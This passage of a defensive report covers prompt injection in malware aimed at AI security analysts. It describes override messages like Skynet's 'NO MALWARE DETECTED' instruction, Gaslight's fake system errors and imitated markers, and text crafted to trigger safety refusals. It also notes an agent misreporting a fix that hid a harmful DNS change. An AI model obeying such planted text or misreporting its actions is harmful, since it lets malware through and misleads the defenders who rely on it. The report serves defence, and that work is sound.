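When an agent uses an employee's account, its actions appear in the logs as the employee's. Jeff Brown, one of the experts IANS quotes, calls the result "attribution collapse", because investigators can't establish who made a change. He points out that a regulated company may then lack the evidence to judge how serious an incident was. IANS recommends giving each agent its own account with the fewest privileges it needs, and logging its activity separately from people's.

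The agent should not write the only record of what it did. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent reported that it had resolved the problem. A separate program that passes the agent's requests to its tools could record each request, the text the agent had just read and the result. If the agent cannot edit or delete those entries, an investigator can compare them with its report and find the DNS change.

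Such a record can help staff notice a harmful action sooner, especially if a program alerts them whenever an agent changes an important setting. It does not stop the first harmful action, however, and it takes up storage and may contain passwords or personal data. The record should also cover the agent's own configuration, memory and tools. Infosecurity Magazine reports that attackers could leave backdoors in all three, so restoring the DNS records might not remove them.

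The record will also contain the hostile text. If the SOC asks another privileged agent to investigate the incident, that agent will read the same false finding and may repeat the change.

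## Malware written to mislead an AI analyst

Tenet tested its planted text in a laboratory, but malware authors have been putting text meant for language models into files they release since at least January 2025. Analysts now often give a model a suspicious file and ask what the file does, so the file's author writes part of the model's prompt. An intruder does the same by choosing a username that ends up in a log.

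Researchers have confirmed that real attackers use such text and have shown in tests that it can mislead or stop some models. But no public report identifies an organisation whose security product let malware through because of it.

### Skynet and an earlier script

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program called Skynet that someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Skynet contained a message meant to make any model that read it forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply "NO MALWARE DETECTED". When Check Point gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the message and continued their analysis.

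Skynet seems to have been an unfinished prototype. It collected files such as a private login key but printed them to its own output instead of sending them to anyone. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that the program was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication". The company does not know why the malware's author included the message.

Check Point presented Skynet as the first attempt of its kind, but Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the idea to a January 2025 script that researchers call FRUITSHELL. The script gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top, written for AI models, falsely describes the script as code that only generates prime numbers. Google's threat researchers have reported FRUITSHELL in real attacks.

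Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. This is good evidence that attackers think the comment is worth including, but weak evidence that it works, because copying two lines takes almost no effort.

### Gaslight's false error messages

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt. Gaslight steals browser data and a copy of the user's password store from Apple computers, and lets its operator run commands on them remotely. Someone uploaded it to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. It contains 38 invented system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in total.

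An AI agent that analyses malware depends on software that calls the model, runs its tools and adds the results, including error messages when a tool fails, to the model's prompt. Gaslight's text imitates these error messages, reporting that an access token has expired, memory or disk space has run out, and operations keep failing. It also includes false warnings about security flaws.

The text in the malware includes false error messages and copies markers that the analysis software might use to separate a file's contents from the software's own messages. A model that mistakes the copies for real markers may treat the false errors as real errors in its own session. It might then stop, skip part of the file or refuse to continue.

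SentinelLABS does not report testing whether this works on any model, and it names no victims. It examined the program without running it and did not have the operator's settings. It attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea, because Apple's malware scanner places it in a family that SentinelLABS had already linked to that country.

Some later accounts take the presence of the text as proof that it worked. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) describes the malware as manipulating AI tools, "causing them to misinterpret or abort analysis". SentinelLABS had described this effect only as the malware's aim.

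### Why an attacker might want no verdict

An attacker can stop the analysis without a false claim about the code, whereas a "harmless" verdict would contradict the rest of the file. Staff may also not investigate an expired token or a full disk, because both are common.

But stopping the analysis helps the attacker only if the surrounding system then lets the file through. A false "harmless" verdict looks like a finished analysis, but a simple program can detect a missing verdict. If the system holds every file that has no verdict, the attacker only delays the file and perhaps wastes some staff time. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) therefore recommends that a scanner escalate any file it refuses to analyse.

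### Text that triggers a safety refusal

Commercial models refused to analyse attack data for Hugging Face's investigators. Those refusals were accidental, but some malware authors try to cause them.

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that spreads through public collections of software packages. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, examined a package that began with text resembling classified documents about weapons. Scrambled malicious code followed. Cohen, who works for the software security company JFrog, gave the file to several models:

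| Model and setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup tried | Refused |
| Gemini, called from other software | Refused |
| Gemini, in its chatbot | Reported the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen | Reported the malware |

In the blocked cases, Cohen could see the model start to describe the suspicious code before a separate safety filter deleted the answer, so a more capable model would not solve the problem. Cohen does not report how many times he ran each test, and he expects results to change as providers adjust their filters. His tests are still the most direct evidence that text from real malware can stop a commercial model. Whether that text would get the package past a company's scanner depends on how the scanner handles a refusal.

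On 8 June 2026, researchers found similar text in a wave of Shai-Hulud attacks called Hades, which infected 37 files across 19 Python packages. Zscaler quotes the security company StepSecurity, which read the text as an instruction to report the package as clean. But Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quotes a different description, which mentions both fake system instructions and content meant to trigger safety rules. The attackers may have wanted either to get a clean report or to trigger those rules.

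It is also unclear who the attackers were. Zscaler links earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP, but someone published the malware's complete source code on 12 May, so anyone could adapt it after that. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* describes a GitHub account, possibly linked to TeamPCP, that contained a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing the profile. Dataminr (2026) lists such strings among TeamPCP's methods.

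ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), published in September, describes the clearest case of such malware being used against a particular target. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacked a target in Ukraine with a script that installed a program for downloading more malware. The script contained a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET takes this as a sign that the group expected the target to use AI in its defences. That is plausible, but the comment was so easy to add that the group may have included it without knowing anything about the target's tools. ESET does not report whether the target had an AI scanner or whether the comment stopped one.

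### How often the text works

Fetterman reports that the most effective techniques influenced the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That rate may make them worth using, unless the text helps defenders detect the malware.

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a script that the company found on its own platform in March 2026. The script contained thousands of lines addressed to AI, in several languages, claiming that the code was safe. Cloudflare's researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven unnamed models on them in 18,400 calls.

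On average, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments. They detected 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when comments made up more than a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can mislead a model, while a large number make it more likely to flag the script.

File size may explain much of this difference. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of what the comments contained. Comments usually make up less than 1% of a very large file, so the group with under 1% comments probably contained more of the scripts that models would have missed anyway. The group with the highest share of comments probably contained more small scripts, which were easy to catch.

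Results for individual models are more convincing because Cloudflare varied the number of comments in the same set of scripts. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with as few as 20 comments, while another's rose to 91% with 1,000 comments. Small numbers of comments hardly affected one flagship model's detection rate.

Attackers can also exploit the limit on how much text a model can read. ESET mentions a package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently so that a model would hit this limit before reaching the malicious code.

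None of these tests measures how often such text succeeds in real attacks. Collections of known malware can't measure it either, because they contain only files that somebody eventually caught. The email security company Sublime Security has seen dozens of phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* quotes one of its engineers as saying, "We did not see it work".

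### What to do when an analysis stops

An aborted analysis deserves attention, as an invented example shows. Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 files a day, ten of which are malicious, and four of those ten contain text that stops the model. About 100 harmless files (1%) also fail, for ordinary reasons such as a lost connection. About 4% of the failed files are then malicious, compared with 0.1% of all files.

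Reviewing all 104 failures at ten minutes each would take more than 17 hours, but the scanner can first retry each file in a new session. If 95% of the ordinary failures succeed on the retry, about nine files remain, four of them malicious, and reviewing all nine takes an hour and a half. If the hostile text doesn't work the second time, the model analyses the file and the attacker has gained little.

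The model should not decide whether its own session has failed. The software that runs it can check whether memory has run out or a token has expired, and compare the result with the model's stated reason for stopping. If the model reports a full disk but the disk has plenty of space, the file being analysed becomes much more suspicious.

If a model refuses to analyse a file, the scanner could send it to a model from another provider. This would have worked with Cohen's sample if the scanner had switched from Claude to ChatGPT, but not if it had switched to another product that used Claude. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET advises companies to find out what their tools do after a refusal and not to rely on a single model to determine whether code is safe.

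### Checks that ignore the text

Comments don't run, so they cannot change what a program does in a sandbox, an isolated computer where analysts observe its behaviour. Arguments addressed to a language model also have no effect on ordinary detection rules. Cohen's package had several warning signs detectable without AI. For example, it supposedly contained only descriptions of data types, yet it ran code during installation.

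Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) offers some support for conventional defences. Of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, 12 turned up on customers' computers, and products from Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, blocked them all. But the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, and the study did not cover text written to mislead AI analysts.

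Conventional checks can also miss this kind of malware. A month after Gaslight reached VirusTotal, none of the site's static scanners, which inspect files without running them, detected it. Apple's rule matched only that exact file. A sandbox might not have revealed much either, since Gaslight needs settings that its operator supplies when it runs. Skynet looked for signs of a virtual machine, which many sandboxes use. Combining these checks with a language model still helps a SOC, because an attacker then has to defeat each of them in a different way.

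Cohen also recommends marking the file clearly as data before the model reads it. Because Gaslight imitates such markers, the software should generate new, unpredictable ones for each file. Markers are unlikely to prevent safety refusals, since the safety filter assesses the whole input.

Removing comments before analysis would have kept the FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker text away from the model without changing how the scripts worked. It would not have removed the messages in Skynet or Gaslight, which are stored as data inside compiled programs.

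### Using the text to find malware

Fetterman argues that text meant for a language model must be in plain language, so defenders can always detect it. Honest programmers have little reason to tell an AI that their code is not malicious. Nine scripts copied the FRUITSHELL comment exactly, so a search for its text would have found them all.

"Always" is too strong, however, because an attacker can reword the text, or encrypt it so that it is readable only after an AI agent unpacks the file. The scanner must therefore search what the model reads, including anything unpacked during analysis.

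Harmless files can also contain instructions for AI. Many software projects include settings that tell coding assistants how to behave, and security researchers publish examples of hostile text. Cloudflare's experiment used only malicious and abusive scripts, so it could not measure how many false alarms a search for such instructions would cause. One model in that experiment was 14 percentage points more likely to flag scripts when the added comments were in Russian. If it reacts the same way to ordinary comments, it could wrongly flag harmless code by Russian-speaking programmers.

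A match is therefore a good reason to send a file to a sandbox or a person, but not enough to call the file malware. An ordinary program should run the search before the language model reads the file, so that the warning is already recorded even if the text then stops the model.
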